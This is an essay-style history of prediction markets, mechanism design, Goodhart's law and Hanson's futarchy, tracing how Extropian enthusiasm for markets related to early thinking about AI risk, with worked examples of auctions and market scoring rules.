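# Markets, mechanism design and the origins of AI risk thinking

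## Markets, optimizers and the people who thought about both

Several of the first writers to argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity were also enthusiastic about markets, including betting markets as a way to run companies and governments. They feared a machine that would skilfully pursue a flawed measure of human good. But some of the institutions they favoured would also choose a measure and push hard to raise it. In *Futarchy and Unfriendly AI* (2015), Jeff Kaufman, writing as jefftk, asked how the same people could think such a machine very dangerous and such institutions very good.

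Three people did most to shape the discussion. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed futarchy, a system in which citizens would vote on a measure of national welfare and betting markets would be used to choose the policies likely to raise it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, became the best-known advocate of the view that a sufficiently capable machine would by default kill everyone. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher long based at Oxford, set out the academic version of this concern in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, whose title refers to a system far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task.

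Much of the argument took place online. The Extropians email list, busiest in the 1990s, was for people who expected technology to lift the ordinary limits on human life. Hanson launched the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006 and at first shared it with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky founded the forum LessWrong in 2009, and its reference page on futarchy includes Hanson's motto for it, "Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs".

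### What a price carries

The economic idea behind betting markets appears in Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which starts from the observation that nobody holds all the facts a sensible economic plan depends on. Experts may know the science, but much useful knowledge is local and short-lived: a shipper knows of a half-empty vessel, a manager knows of an idle machine. Hayek argued that a central planner cannot collect such facts as statistics, because compiling statistics means lumping together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may determine the right decision.

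In Hayek's example, a source of tin dries up or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal, so tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Manufacturers then use less tin or switch to substitutes, which raises the price of the substitutes and leads the people who use those to make similar adjustments. Hardly any of them need to know what happened to the tin. They can learn from the price how much harder tin has become to get, which is the one fact that bears on their own decisions. Hayek thought tens of thousands of strangers would move in the right direction without anyone giving an order, though he did not think they would adjust perfectly.

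In the tin market this information is a by-product of buying and selling metal. A prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, is run for the information in its price. Suppose a contract that pays 1 dollar if a certain candidate wins an election, and nothing otherwise, trades at 30 cents. A trader who puts the candidate's chances at 40 percent expects an average payout of 40 cents, and so a gain of 10 cents from buying. A trader who puts the chances at 20 percent would rather sell, taking 30 cents now against an expected payout of 20 cents later. Someone who believes the probability is *q* expects to make *q* − *p* dollars by buying at price *p*. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until the two balance. Onlookers then read a price of 30 cents as a 30 percent chance. Anyone with a better estimate can profit by trading, which moves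 the price towards that estimate.

That reading assumes that traders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average payout, as Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) explain in *Prediction Markets*. The assumption seems reasonable for small bets, but it fails when the event affects the traders' own finances. A contract that pays a dollar in a depression pays when people need the money most, so they may buy it for 30 cents even if they believe the chance of a depression is only 20 percent.

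Manski (2006), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, pointed out that the price can be hard to interpret when traders disagree, even if they are risk-neutral. Suppose every trader has the same sum to stake, and a contract costs 30 cents to back the candidate and 70 cents to bet against. A sceptic's money then buys fewer contracts than a believer's, so the two sides match only when 30 percent of the traders are believers and 70 percent are sceptics. The price therefore shows little more than that 30 percent of traders put the chance above 30 percent. If the believers are only just above that figure and the sceptics think the candidate has no hope, the average belief is about 9 percent. If the believers are certain of victory and the sceptics are just below 30 percent, the average is about 51 percent. In general, Manski showed, the average belief lies in an interval centred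 on the price. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that in a broad class of models the price is usually close to the average belief, so the extreme cases require rather special patterns of opinion.

Trading records are now large enough to test how well prices match outcomes. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, did this with 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two big prediction exchanges. Cryptocurrency contracts came true about as often as their prices implied, and so did sports contracts in their last two days. Political prices were too close to 50 cents. By Le's estimate, a political contract on Kalshi that trades at 70 cents a week before the outcome has a true chance of about 83 percent. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, found that prices in Kalshi's sports markets matched outcomes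 closely midway through a contract's life but departed from them sharply near expiry.

Very cheap contracts may be a special case. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, calculated that Polymarket purchases at under 10 cents lost about 19 cents on the dollar, which suggests that buyers overrate long shots. I would not rely on that number, because the margin of error includes zero, and when they grouped related contracts by event and counted each event equally, the loss became a gain of about 4 percent.

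A prediction market price of 30 cents is a fair first estimate of a 30 percent chance, but it is more reliable for a ball game than for an election. Of the six fields Le compared, politics had by far the worst calibrated prices, which is a problem for any plan to govern by them.

### Rules that make honesty pay

Hayek stressed that nobody had designed the price system. Mechanism design, by contrast, is the branch of economics that designs rules under which self-interested people produce a chosen outcome. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' survey accompanying that year's Nobel prize in economics, traces the field to Leonid Hurwicz. In 1960 he described a mechanism as a system in which people send messages and a fixed rule turns the messages into a result. In an auction the messages are bids. But people know things the designer does not, above all how much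 they want something, and they will lie about it if that helps them. Hurwicz later called a mechanism incentive-compatible if each participant does best by telling the truth whatever the others do.

An ordinary sealed-bid auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the amount they bid, fails this test. A person who values a concert ticket at 100 dollars gains nothing by bidding 100, so it makes sense to bid less, and how much less depends on a guess about what everyone else will bid. William Vickrey proposed a small change in his 1961 paper *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*. The highest bidder still wins, but pays only the second-highest bid.

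Scientific American's *How Honesty Won This Economist a Nobel Prize* uses that 100-dollar ticket to show why bidders gain nothing by bidding above or below what the ticket is worth to them. A bid determines whether the bidder wins, but not the price they pay. If the best rival bid is 70 dollars, an honest bid of 100 wins the ticket for 70, a gain of 30. A bid of 500 has the same result, while a bid of 60 loses the auction and misses out on that gain. If the best rival bid is 120, the honest bidder loses the auction and is no worse off, but someone who bids 500 pays 120 for a ticket worth 100, a loss of 20.

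Brown University's *Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2025) proves the general case in a few lines, using the same reasoning. If the item is worth *v* to a bidder and the highest rival bid is *p*, winning brings the bidder *v* − *p* and losing brings zero. The bidder therefore wants to win when *v* is above *p* and lose when it is below. Bidding exactly *v* achieves this in both cases, and the bidder does not need to know *p*.

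The guarantee holds only if bidders do not collude, as Vickrey assumed. He also saw that a seller might cheat by planting a false bid just under the top one, so someone trustworthy has to handle the bids. Getting people to report honestly can also cost money. Economists later extended the idea to public projects, such as a bridge. People report what the bridge is worth to them, and the government builds it if the reports add up to more than the cost. Each person then pays the cost minus the total that everyone else reported. Suppose the bridge costs 100 and three people value it at 50, 40 and 30. The total is 120, so the government builds the bridge, and the three people pay 30, 20 and 10. Nobody has a reason to lie, but the payments add up to only 60, which leaves the government 40 short.

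Hurwicz proved that this kind of difficulty arises even in a standard economy of people trading goods, where no incentive-compatible mechanism can both leave every participant at least as well off as before and guarantee full efficiency. The Academy's survey reports a result more favorable to markets. When buyers and sellers both post prices, the price comes closer to reflecting everything they privately know as the number of traders grows, which is roughly Hayek's claim with its conditions stated.

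Mechanism designers take participants' selfishness as given and look for rules under which it does no harm. This approach works as long as the participants cannot break or rewrite the rules.

### Optimizers and flawed measures

An optimizer is any process, human or machine, that steers the world towards states that score high on some measure. A chess program and a profit-maximizing firm are both optimizers. It is less clear whether a whole market counts, since Hayek's tin users each pursue their own ends and nobody keeps a total score. A futarchy would have an official score, so it clearly fits the definition.

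An optimizer is misaligned when it pursues goals that conflict with those of the people affected. In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, Yudkowsky (2016) listed the "orthogonality thesis" first. This is the claim that intelligence can serve any compact goal, so making a machine more intelligent does not by itself make it kind. A standard example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It bears people no ill will, but it could turn the atoms in their bodies into paperclips. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs would not be "automatically nice" but complained that the rest of the thesis was too full of jargon to judge.

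A measure that looks good can still fail when it is optimized, which is a harder problem than avoiding an obviously silly goal like making paperclips. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimization causes the statistical link between a goal and its stand-in measure to collapse. The name comes from Charles Goodhart, a British economist who noticed something similar in monetary policy in 1975.

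The usual institutional example is a story from colonial India, which Manheim and Garrabrant call "supposed". British officials wanted fewer cobras and offered a reward for dead ones. Some people began to breed cobras, kill them and collect the money, and the country ended up with more snakes than before. Before the reward, a dead cobra was decent evidence of one fewer cobra at large. The reward gave people a reason to produce dead cobras without reducing the number at large. A teacher who alters pupils' grades does the same on a smaller scale, since the grades rise without the pupils learning more.

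Machines can produce the effect without cheating. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a program that learns too simple a formula, which fits its data but fails outside their range. As an invented example, suppose a program chooses how much fertilizer to spread, and a dose of *x* really raises the harvest by 10*x* − *x*². The program has data only for doses between 0 and 1, so it learns the formula 9*x*, which fits quite well there. If it may choose only among doses that farmers have tried, it picks 1 and the harvest goes up by 9, as predicted. If it may choose any dose up to 12, it picks 12, because the formula predicts a gain of 108. The harvest actually falls by 24, and the best dose would have been 5.

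A version of the problem remains even when the measure is right on average. Suppose a score equals true quality plus random error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. A candidate that scores 10 points above average should be only about 5 points better in true quality, because selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this form of the problem as unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is also the mildest form, since the chosen candidate should still be better than average.

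The arithmetic is the same whether a ministry, a company or a computer does the choosing. How hard the chooser optimizes matters a great deal, which is why Manheim and Garrabrant thought the effect especially important for AI. The program with the bad formula did the farmers some good as long as it could not go beyond the doses they had already tried.

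## 1988 to 1999: betting on ideas among the Extropians

In 1988 the same circle of technologists produced two proposals for new kinds of market. Mark Miller and Eric Drexler wanted computer programs to trade with one another, and Robin Hanson wanted people to trade in claims about science. All three had ties to Xanadu, a project to build a worldwide system of linked documents years before the web existed.

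### Programs that pay rent

Drexler was already known for *Engines of Creation*, a 1986 book about nanotechnology, or building things molecule by molecule. According to Reason's *How 1990s Libertarians Laid the Groundwork for Cryptocurrency*, Miller and Drexler studied Hayek on the advice of their friend Phil Salin, an entrepreneur, and in 1990 an economics journal called the three the "high-tech Hayekians".

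Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, applied Hayek's argument against central planners to the operating system, the software that shares out a computer's resources. Operating systems do this by fixed general rules that depend little on which job matters most at a given moment. Miller and Drexler proposed that programs should buy the resources they need instead, and called this "agoric" computing, after the Greek word for a marketplace.

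In an agoric system, the owner of a machine charges programs for processor time and memory. Each program passes its costs on to the programs or people that use it, and may add a royalty for its author. Processor time goes to the highest bidder, and a waiting program's bid rises automatically until it succeeds. Programs that rely on a stored item pay fees to cover the rent on its memory, and the system deletes any item whose rent is not covered. *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988) notes that this would delete even loops of useless items that refer only to each other, because they can pass money back and forth but have no income from outside.

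Prices would also guide finer choices, such as whether a program should store a result or recompute it. Suppose other programs request a result 20 times an hour, and each computation costs 3 cents. Storing the result makes sense if the memory costs less than 60 cents an hour. If memory becomes scarce and the rent rises to 70 cents, the program does better to delete the result and recompute it on request, which frees the memory for something more valuable. The program can make this choice itself, without instructions from a central scheduler.

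Mechanism design depends on participants being unable to break the rules. Miller and Drexler thought software had an advantage over law in this respect, because a well-built computer system can make it impossible for one program to read or alter another, while the law can only punish a thief. They acknowledged that a program running underneath the layer that enforces the rules can ignore them and "wreak havoc" on the programs above.

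In the paper's section on artificial intelligence, Miller and Drexler suggested that human society as a whole was the most intelligent system then known. They judged a system's intelligence by the range of goals it can achieve and how quickly and efficiently it achieves them. By that measure, no individual comes close to the computer industry. They expected a large agoric system to become intelligent in the same way, as people added programs that embodied pieces of their knowledge. But such a system "will typically have no goals", because the goals belong to its many members, so a market could be more intelligent than any person without being an optimizer.

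Miller and Drexler expected consumer choice to make these markets serve human purposes, perhaps better than anything programmers could plan or understand. That depends on the consumers being human, but in the same paper Miller and Drexler imagine programs that hire people to solve problems for them, and programs that buy hardware as an investment. If programs came to do most of the spending, most consumer choices would no longer be made by humans.

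Nobody had yet built a full agoric system. Miller and Drexler thought this was mainly because the need wasn't urgent, since in a small system the overhead of accounting and negotiation outweighs the benefits. They thought this would change as networks grew.

### A futures market in ideas

Hanson, whose day job was AI research, thought of "idea futures" in the autumn of 1988. A press profile, *A real marketplace of ideas* (1995), credits the free-market arguments of libertarian friends. Ars Electronica's *Idea Futures* (1995), a history that Hanson wrote with two programmers, adds a more partisan motive. Hanson's circle believed in technologies that many academics dismissed, and expected people willing to bet to take its side.

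*Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson 1990) argued that academics are rewarded too early, because publications, grants and tenure depend on what other insiders think of their work today, whether or not it later proves correct. This favours people who tell a good story. Reviewers also risk nothing of their own when they approve or reject a paper, unlike investors who back a product.

Hanson's *Idea Futures* (1992) explained the alternative in *Extropy*, a journal that Max More and Tom Bell had started in 1988 as graduate students in Los Angeles. Anyone may write a claim. In Hanson's fictional example, the claim comes from Pat, a physics student with an unfashionable theory about detecting neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. Pat pays a judging group 100 dollars to check that the claim is precise enough for the group to decide in 2013.

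A bank then takes in a dollar and issues two coupons. One pays a dollar if the claim is true, and the other pays a dollar if it is false. Exactly one will pay out, so the bank risks nothing. It will buy back a complete pair for a dollar at any time. The coupons trade separately. Pat buys "true" coupons at about 30 cents, and sceptical students buy "false" coupons at about 70 cents. An automatic market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell, keeps trade going when few people are interested. Pat funds the market maker with 200 dollars, which it may lose.

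A bet that lasts for decades would tie up money that could be earning a return elsewhere. Hanson therefore proposed that the bank pay interest on the stakes, or that people bet in shares. One coupon would deliver a share of General Motors if the claim came true, and the other would deliver the share if it did not.

Judging costs money, and the fee is deducted from what the coupons pay, so traders have a reason to sell once the answer is clear, and the judges may never have to meet. If the stakes are too small to cover the fee, the bank holds a lottery. Suppose traders have 1,000 dollars at stake and have agreed to give up at most a tenth of it, but judging costs 1,000 dollars. The bank gambles the whole sum on a one-in-ten chance of multiplying it by ten. If the gamble fails, the coupons are worthless and nobody needs a verdict. If it succeeds, the stakes grow to 10,000 dollars, and a tenth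 of that pays the judges. Before the lottery, the holder of a winning coupon can expect an average of 90 cents on the dollar, the same as if judging had cost only 100 dollars.

Hanson also described conditional markets, in which trades are cancelled and refunded unless a stated condition is met. A trader might pay 40 cents for a bet that growth will rise if the government adopts a certain tax. If the government adopts it, the bet pays a dollar if growth rises and nothing if it does not. The trader gets the 40 cents back if the tax is not adopted. The price is an estimate of the chance that growth will rise given the tax, and Hanson later built futarchy on prices of this kind.

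### What the bets reward

A trader who buys a coupon at 20 cents gains 80 cents if right, while one who buys the opposite coupon at 80 cents can gain only 20. Being right therefore pays much more when the majority disagrees, and a trader who is wrong loses money either way.

Hanson illustrated the point with Alfred Wegener, who published the theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an intellectual outcast in 1930, about three decades before geologists began to take it seriously. With idea futures, Wegener could have offered to bet on his theory at odds implying at least a 20 percent chance that it was right. Geologists who called the theory impossible would then have had to bet against it or let those odds stand, since silence or ridicule would not have changed them.

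The story of Pat is less optimistic than one might expect from an advocate. When the odds stand at about 15 percent, a senator asks why nobody is testing the theory. The university quietly bets against it with its own funds, the odds fall to 2 percent, and the senator drops the matter. But the 100,000 dollars now in the market attracts speculators, who pay students to check the calculations. After more swings in the odds, experiments confirm the theory. Pat makes 700,000 dollars on a stake of 20,000 but never gets an academic post, while the professor who dismissed the theory, and never bet any money, still has tenure. So in Hanson's own scenario the market takes several years to correct the manipulation, which by then has misled a politician.

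The market also rewards honesty in a narrow sense. In another of Hanson's scenarios, a laboratory spends about 300,000 dollars measuring the neutrino's mass. It keeps the result secret, buys coupons while the odds are still wrong, then publishes and sells at a profit of 400,000 dollars. The laboratory has good reason to find the truth and bet on it, but also to say nothing until it has finished buying. Vickrey's auction gives a stricter incentive for honesty, because the honest bid is the best one whatever the other bidders do. Hanson was aware of the difference, and his list of likely objections included incentives to keep secrets and start false rumours.

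The same list includes a claim that nuclear war will destroy 90 percent of the world by 2020. Someone who bets correctly on such a catastrophe may be unable to collect, so the price could stay low even if traders were very worried. If the claim is that AI will kill everyone, no one would be left to collect. Betting markets are therefore poorly suited to measuring existential risk directly, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The 1992 article does mention AI, but as something readers might be curious about: "When will A.I.s be bucking for my job?"

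### From the common room to the web

Hanson was a consultant at Xanadu, where the first trial took place on the wall of the main common room. In March 1989 two chemists had announced "cold fusion", nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Hanson recalls in *A 1990 Corporate Prediction Market* that from April employees and consultants could bet on whether, by the start of 1991, a small device of this kind would produce more power than it used. Eighteen people took part, using a paper market maker, and everyone could see everyone else's stakes. The price fell slowly to 7 percent by May 1990.

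The market that replaced it was on whether Xanadu would deliver its product before the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping died. The manager, Marc Stiegler, wanted employees to think about the risk of delay. The price began at around 70 percent, and trading continued until 1992, when Xanadu lost the support of its owner, the software company Autodesk. Deng died before any product appeared.

A single miss at 70 percent proves little, since three in ten such claims should fail. An employee's comment on Hanson's account is more useful evidence. All the active traders were software developers, who could follow the progress of the code but knew little about what was happening at the parent company, so the price could not include information that none of them had. Hanson also conceded that making the bets public may have been a mistake. An employee who bet against the product did so in front of colleagues.

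Gambling laws were an obstacle to anything bigger with real money. In 1994 David McFadzean showed Hanson's *Extropy* article to a discussion group in Calgary, whose usual topics included neural networks and artificial life. Two members, Sean Morgan and Mark James, turned it into a web game with play money, and they announced a test version to the Extropians list on September 23. The game began as Idea Futures and later became the Foresight Exchange. Players could add their own claims. According to Ars Electronica, about 30 people were using it within a month and more than 600 by April 1995. By June 1996 it had over 1,500 players and 200 questions, according to Hanson's web page on idea futures. Hanson found the odds "often too optimistic", though good for play money.

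Some early prices on AI come from a separate market, set up by a group with a confusingly similar name. The Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit concerned with nanotechnology and other future technologies, started this real-money market for its senior associates in 1999. Foresight Institute's *Idea Futures Activity at the 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) lists two new claims that grew out of an evening's discussion of AI. One was that the first intelligence in a computer would be an upload, a copy made by reading the structure of a particular brain. The best offer to buy was 52 cents and the best offer to sell was 55, so traders thought this slightly more likely than not. The other was that an upload would happen before 2030. The offers for that claim were 20 and 60 cents, too far apart to give much indication of how likely traders thought it was.

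Hanson wrote a third claim, that world output would double between 2025 and 2030. That would take growth of about 15 percent a year. The claim's price was between 25 and 50 cents.

That year's gathering added only 1,300 dollars to the whole market, so these figures reflect the hunches of a few enthusiasts. The three claims concerned how and when machine intelligence would arrive and how fast the economy would grow, not whether the machines would be safe. The bet on uploads looks wrong so far, because today's most capable systems are trained software, not copies of human brains.

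### Spontaneous order, and its removal

One of the five original principles of the Extropians' creed was "spontaneous order", Hayek's term for order that arises without anyone designing it. *The Extropian Principles*, in the version posted to the list in July 1996, explains it as support for "decentralized, voluntaristic social coordination processes", along with tolerance, personal responsibility and liberty. In *Order Without Orderers*, More (1991) had first treated respect for spontaneous order as a constraint on transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits. They were planning very large changes to society, and he argued that they were obliged to consider what should constrain them.

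The principle's wording covers only social arrangements, but Extropians also applied the idea to machines. The description of *Extropy* printed with Hanson's 1992 article gives "free markets, neural networks, evolutionary processes" as examples of spontaneous order. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, whose behaviour comes from repeated small adjustments rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Max More also used the comparison to support his economic ideas, telling the Ottawa Citizen (1995) that research on self-organizing systems was confirming them.

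Markets and neural networks are alike in how their order arises, since no one lays out the final pattern in either case. The comparison is weaker when it comes to goals, because engineers usually train a neural network to score well on a chosen measure. That makes training an optimizer, with all the dangers of a flawed measure. Someone who trusts markets because nobody is in charge of them therefore has no similar reason to trust a trained network.

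More, meanwhile, was losing faith in spontaneous order as a foundation. In August 1996 More told the list that "Self-Ownership" would replace it, and a month later explained that free markets and spontaneous order would survive as parts of the new principle. That plan did not last. When a list member proposed an economy without money in 1998, More replied that such a system would be perfectly compatible with Extropian ideas if it could be made to work, as would any other economic change that preserved freedom, experimentation and improvement. More had therefore decided to drop "any talk of markets as fundamental". In October, More (1998) announced in *Extropian Principles 3.0* that "Open Society" had replaced spontaneous order.

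In *v2.5 vs v3.0*, a list post from October 2000, a member complained that three "redundant and boring" principles had replaced spontaneous order. The movement's founder had already demoted markets from a principle to one possible means.

### Who was on the list

*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which introduces a searchable archive, counts about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. It also repeats the eleven notable members named on Wikipedia, who include Hanson, Drexler, Yudkowsky, Bostrom, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks. These eleven are only about one author in 180, and they were selected for what they became known for, often years afterwards.

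Later histories are similarly selective. Reason presents the Extropians as a prelude to cryptocurrency, so it emphasises digital cash. *Extropia's Children Redux* (Evans, 2023) traces both cryptocurrency and modern thinking about AI risk back to them. The documents of the time support a more modest connection. Hanson published in *Extropy*, the Calgary programmers launched their game on the list, and Hanson's bibliography, *Idea Futures Publications*, lists a 1997 paper by Bell in favour of idea futures. These people clearly read one another and liked the same ideas. Long afterwards, critics made the separate claim that the Extropians' libertarian politics had shaped how some of them later saw the dangers of AI.

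## 2000 to 2007: government by betting market

In 2000 Hanson proposed that conditional markets should decide which policies become law, a system he named futarchy. Members of the Extropians list were arguing about it by July. Bostrom called the idea "very interesting and definitely worth exploring further". Yudkowsky was more doubtful, warning that "one wild-eyed millionaire could blow the whole system" because rich people who like to bet are not necessarily competent or well informed.

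Bostrom also wondered why companies did not already make decisions like this, since they compete fiercely and are always looking for better ways to manage themselves. Hanson replied that management is a technology, that technologies improve, and that companies did not do this partly because nobody had thought of it.

### The case for futarchy

*Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson 2000) bases its case for futarchy on three assumptions: that democracies fail largely because they do not gather enough of the available information, that speculative markets are the best institutions we know for gathering it, and that people can tell after the fact whether a nation has done well or badly. Hanson wanted only to show that futarchy deserved a prototype, and he offered no formal model or statistical test. He wrote as an engineer, who will work on a concept with a 5 percent chance of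 success if success would pay thirty times the cost of trying.

Hanson cited surveys in which only 29 percent of American adults could name their member of Congress and only 24 percent could identify the First Amendment. He acknowledged that such ignorance may do little harm, because random mistakes cancel out in a large election and voters can take cues from parties and newspapers. He therefore put more weight on questions where the public and experts differ systematically, such as tariffs and immigration, where policy tends to follow public opinion rather than expert advice. Democracies' economies also grow at very different rates, and Hanson blamed much of the difference on policies that experts knew to be bad.

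That last step is the weakest. A government may keep a tariff because it pleases a powerful industry, even though everyone involved knows the tariff is harmful. Hanson accepted that such failures exist, but found it hard to believe that bad policies would be nearly as common if everybody knew they were bad.

The evidence on markets was more direct. Racetrack odds beat racetrack experts, and orange juice futures improved on government weather forecasts. Markets inside Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales six times out of eight. Election markets came closer to the result than national opinion polls in 451 of 596 comparisons. Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. If the Hewlett-Packard markets had been no more accurate than the official forecasts, they would still have won at least six times out of eight about one time in seven. A poll measures opinion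 on the day people answer it and does not forecast the result. Hanson also noted that nobody had compared markets directly with academic-style institutions, the main alternative source of policy advice.

Hanson explained how markets could beat polls when both draw on the same fallible people. In one study of election betting, most traders showed the usual biases, such as expecting their favourite to win. But prices depended heavily on a minority who made offers for others to accept, and these traders invested twice as much as the rest and made one sixth as many errors. *Futarchy*, Hanson's short manifesto, says more bluntly that people who know they are not experts "shut up", and those who do not know it lose their money and then shut up too.

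None of these successes involved predicting how a law would affect a whole country decades later. Hanson argued on the list that stock prices already forecast "out to infinity", since a share is a claim on all future profits. Peter McCluskey, another list member, replied that few investors try to look more than five years ahead, because an investor who already sees slightly further than the others gains little by looking further still.

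On measuring success, Hanson thought it reasonably clear that people in Sweden were more satisfied with their lives than people in Ethiopia. Economists already recommend policies because statistics suggest that they raise gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. He argued that anyone who does this should be just as willing to follow a market estimate of GDP, because speculators can read the same statistics and probably have good reasons when they bet against what those statistics suggest.

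But a measure of national welfare must be much more precise to distinguish the effects of two tax bills than to distinguish Sweden from Ethiopia. Hanson conceded that most single decisions would have no detectable effect on national welfare, so he proposed bundling them. For example, speculators might approve a general rule for all stadiums, under which further markets would judge each stadium by a narrower measure than national welfare, such as its profits.

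### From the vote to the payout

Under futarchy, voters elect representatives whose main job is to define national welfare as a formula and oversee its measurement. Hanson called the result GDP+. One simple version takes the square root of GDP in each year and averages it over the future, giving each year a few percent less weight than the one before. Taking the square root separately for different groups gives some weight to equality. Two groups with incomes of 100 each score 10 + 10 = 20, while groups with incomes of 196 and 4 have the same total income but score 14 + 2 = 16. Representatives could add lifespan, leisure, the environment or the welfare of foreigners and animals.

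Hanson meant the system to be ideologically neutral. It could produce "anything from an extreme socialism to an extreme minarchy" (a state that does very little), depending on the formula and on what speculators believed.

Suppose somebody proposes a policy, and the welfare score always lies between 0 and 1. As with idea futures, a bank takes in a dollar and issues assets in return, but now there are four. Two of them pay only if the government adopts the policy. One pays the welfare score in dollars, and the other pays a dollar minus the score. The remaining two make the same payments only if the government rejects the policy. Either way, the bank pays out a dollar in total.

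Suppose "pays welfare if adopted" trades at 30 cents. That price depends both on how well traders expect the country to do under the policy and on how likely they think the government is to adopt it. "Pays 1 if adopted", which is the two adoption assets held together, trades at 60 cents, so traders see a 60 percent chance of adoption. Dividing 0.30 by 0.60 gives 0.50, the welfare score they expect if the policy goes ahead. "Pays welfare if rejected" trades at 18 cents and "pays 1 if rejected" at 40 cents, which gives 0.18 / 0.40 = 0.45, so traders expect the country to do better with the policy than without it.

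A trader who thinks welfare under the policy will be 0.55, not 0.50, can profit from the difference. The trader pays the bank a dollar, receives one "pays 1 if adopted" and one "pays 1 if rejected", and swaps the first for two units of "pays welfare if adopted". If the government rejects the policy, those two units are worthless, but the other asset returns the dollar. If the government adopts it, the trader collects $1.10 if official agencies later measure welfare at 0.55, or $0.90 if they measure it at 0.45. The final figure may be many years away, so traders could again stake shares, this time in a stock index fund.

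The decision comes much earlier, because a policy becomes law as soon as the market "clearly" estimates that it would raise welfare. As an illustration, Hanson suggested that the gap between the two estimates should be at least twice the spread between the best offers to buy and to sell, averaged over each of two consecutive weeks. In the example the gap is 0.05, so a spread of 0.02 in each market would be narrow enough, but 0.03 would be too wide. Anyone could propose a policy for a fee of, say, 100,000 dollars, and would get ten times that back if it passed.

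Hanson added a veto to catch mistakes in the welfare formula. A second market estimates the policy's effect on welfare as representatives will define it a year later. Someone who notices that the current formula rewards something absurd can bet that the representatives will correct it. If other traders agree, the second market's estimate becomes negative and the policy is vetoed.

He suggested starting with a company rather than a country. A company might use markets to decide whether to replace its chief executive. Traders would buy and sell its stock on the condition that the executive leaves by the end of the quarter, or on the condition that the executive stays. The board would have to replace the executive if the first price stayed clearly above the second. A central bank might come next, with markets on whether to raise, lower or hold interest rates.

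Yudkowsky's wild-eyed millionaire would have a strong motive to interfere in any of these, since moving a price could now change a law. Hanson answered that even Bill Gates, then the richest person alive, had little money compared with all speculators together. Traders let a buyer push a price up only if they suspect that the buyer knows something. If they can see that someone is buying for another reason, they sell until the price comes back down, and profit at that person's expense. When they are unsure of a manipulator's motives, they sometimes underestimate the manipulation and sometimes overestimate it, so the manipulator adds noise to the price but no bias on average. Hanson and colleagues found support for this in laboratory experiments. The argument requires other traders with plenty of money, and a market on an obscure proposal might not have them.

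### A market maker with a fixed budget

A more basic problem is that a trader in a thin market may find nobody to bet against. Idea futures already used an automatic market maker in such cases. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, Hanson (2003) proposed a version called a market scoring rule, in which the sponsor knows in advance the most it can lose.

The idea starts from the logarithmic scoring rule, which pays a single forecaster based on the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70 percent, and reports a probability *r*, expects a payment proportional to 0.7 ln *r* + 0.3 ln(1 − *r*). This is largest when *r* is 0.7, so the forecaster does best by reporting honestly.

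In the market version, anyone may replace the current forecast with a new one. They receive the payment due on their own forecast but must pay the previous forecaster the amount due on the old one. When a hundred people do this in turn, each payment in the middle of the chain goes from one forecaster to another. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that the sponsor's cost therefore depends only on the first and last forecasts, however many people trade in between.

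Traders need not think about forecasts at all, because an equivalent version sells them ordinary shares that pay a dollar each. Chen and Pennock, in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, give the formula. If traders hold *q*₁ shares in one outcome and *q*₂ in the other, the total they have paid so far is tracked by the cost function

*C* = *b* ln(exp(*q*₁/*b*) + exp(*q*₂/*b*)).

A trade costs whatever it adds to *C*. The price of a share in the first outcome is exp(*q*₁/*b*) divided by exp(*q*₁/*b*) + exp(*q*₂/*b*). The sponsor chooses *b*.

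If *b* is 100, then before anyone trades, *C* is 100 ln 2, or about 69.3, and a share in either outcome costs 50 cents. A trader who buys 50 shares in the first outcome raises *C* to about 97.4 and pays the difference, about 28.1 dollars, or 56 cents a share on average. The price is now about 62 cents. If the outcome happens, the trader receives 50 dollars, a gain of 21.9, and otherwise loses the 28.1. A trader who puts the chance at 62 percent should stop buying here, because the next share costs as much as it is worth.

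Suppose a second trader is more confident and buys until the price reaches 90 cents. That takes about 170 more shares and costs about 132.8 dollars. If the outcome happens, the market maker owes nearly 220 dollars and has collected 161, a loss of about 59. Further buying brings the loss closer to 69.3 dollars but never above it. The sponsor can regard this maximum loss as the price of a forecast. In general, the limit is *b* times the logarithm of the number of outcomes.

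A larger *b* makes the price move less with each trade but increases the sponsor's possible loss. With *b* = 1,000, the same purchase of 50 shares would move the price only from 50 to about 51 cents, and the sponsor could lose up to 693 dollars.

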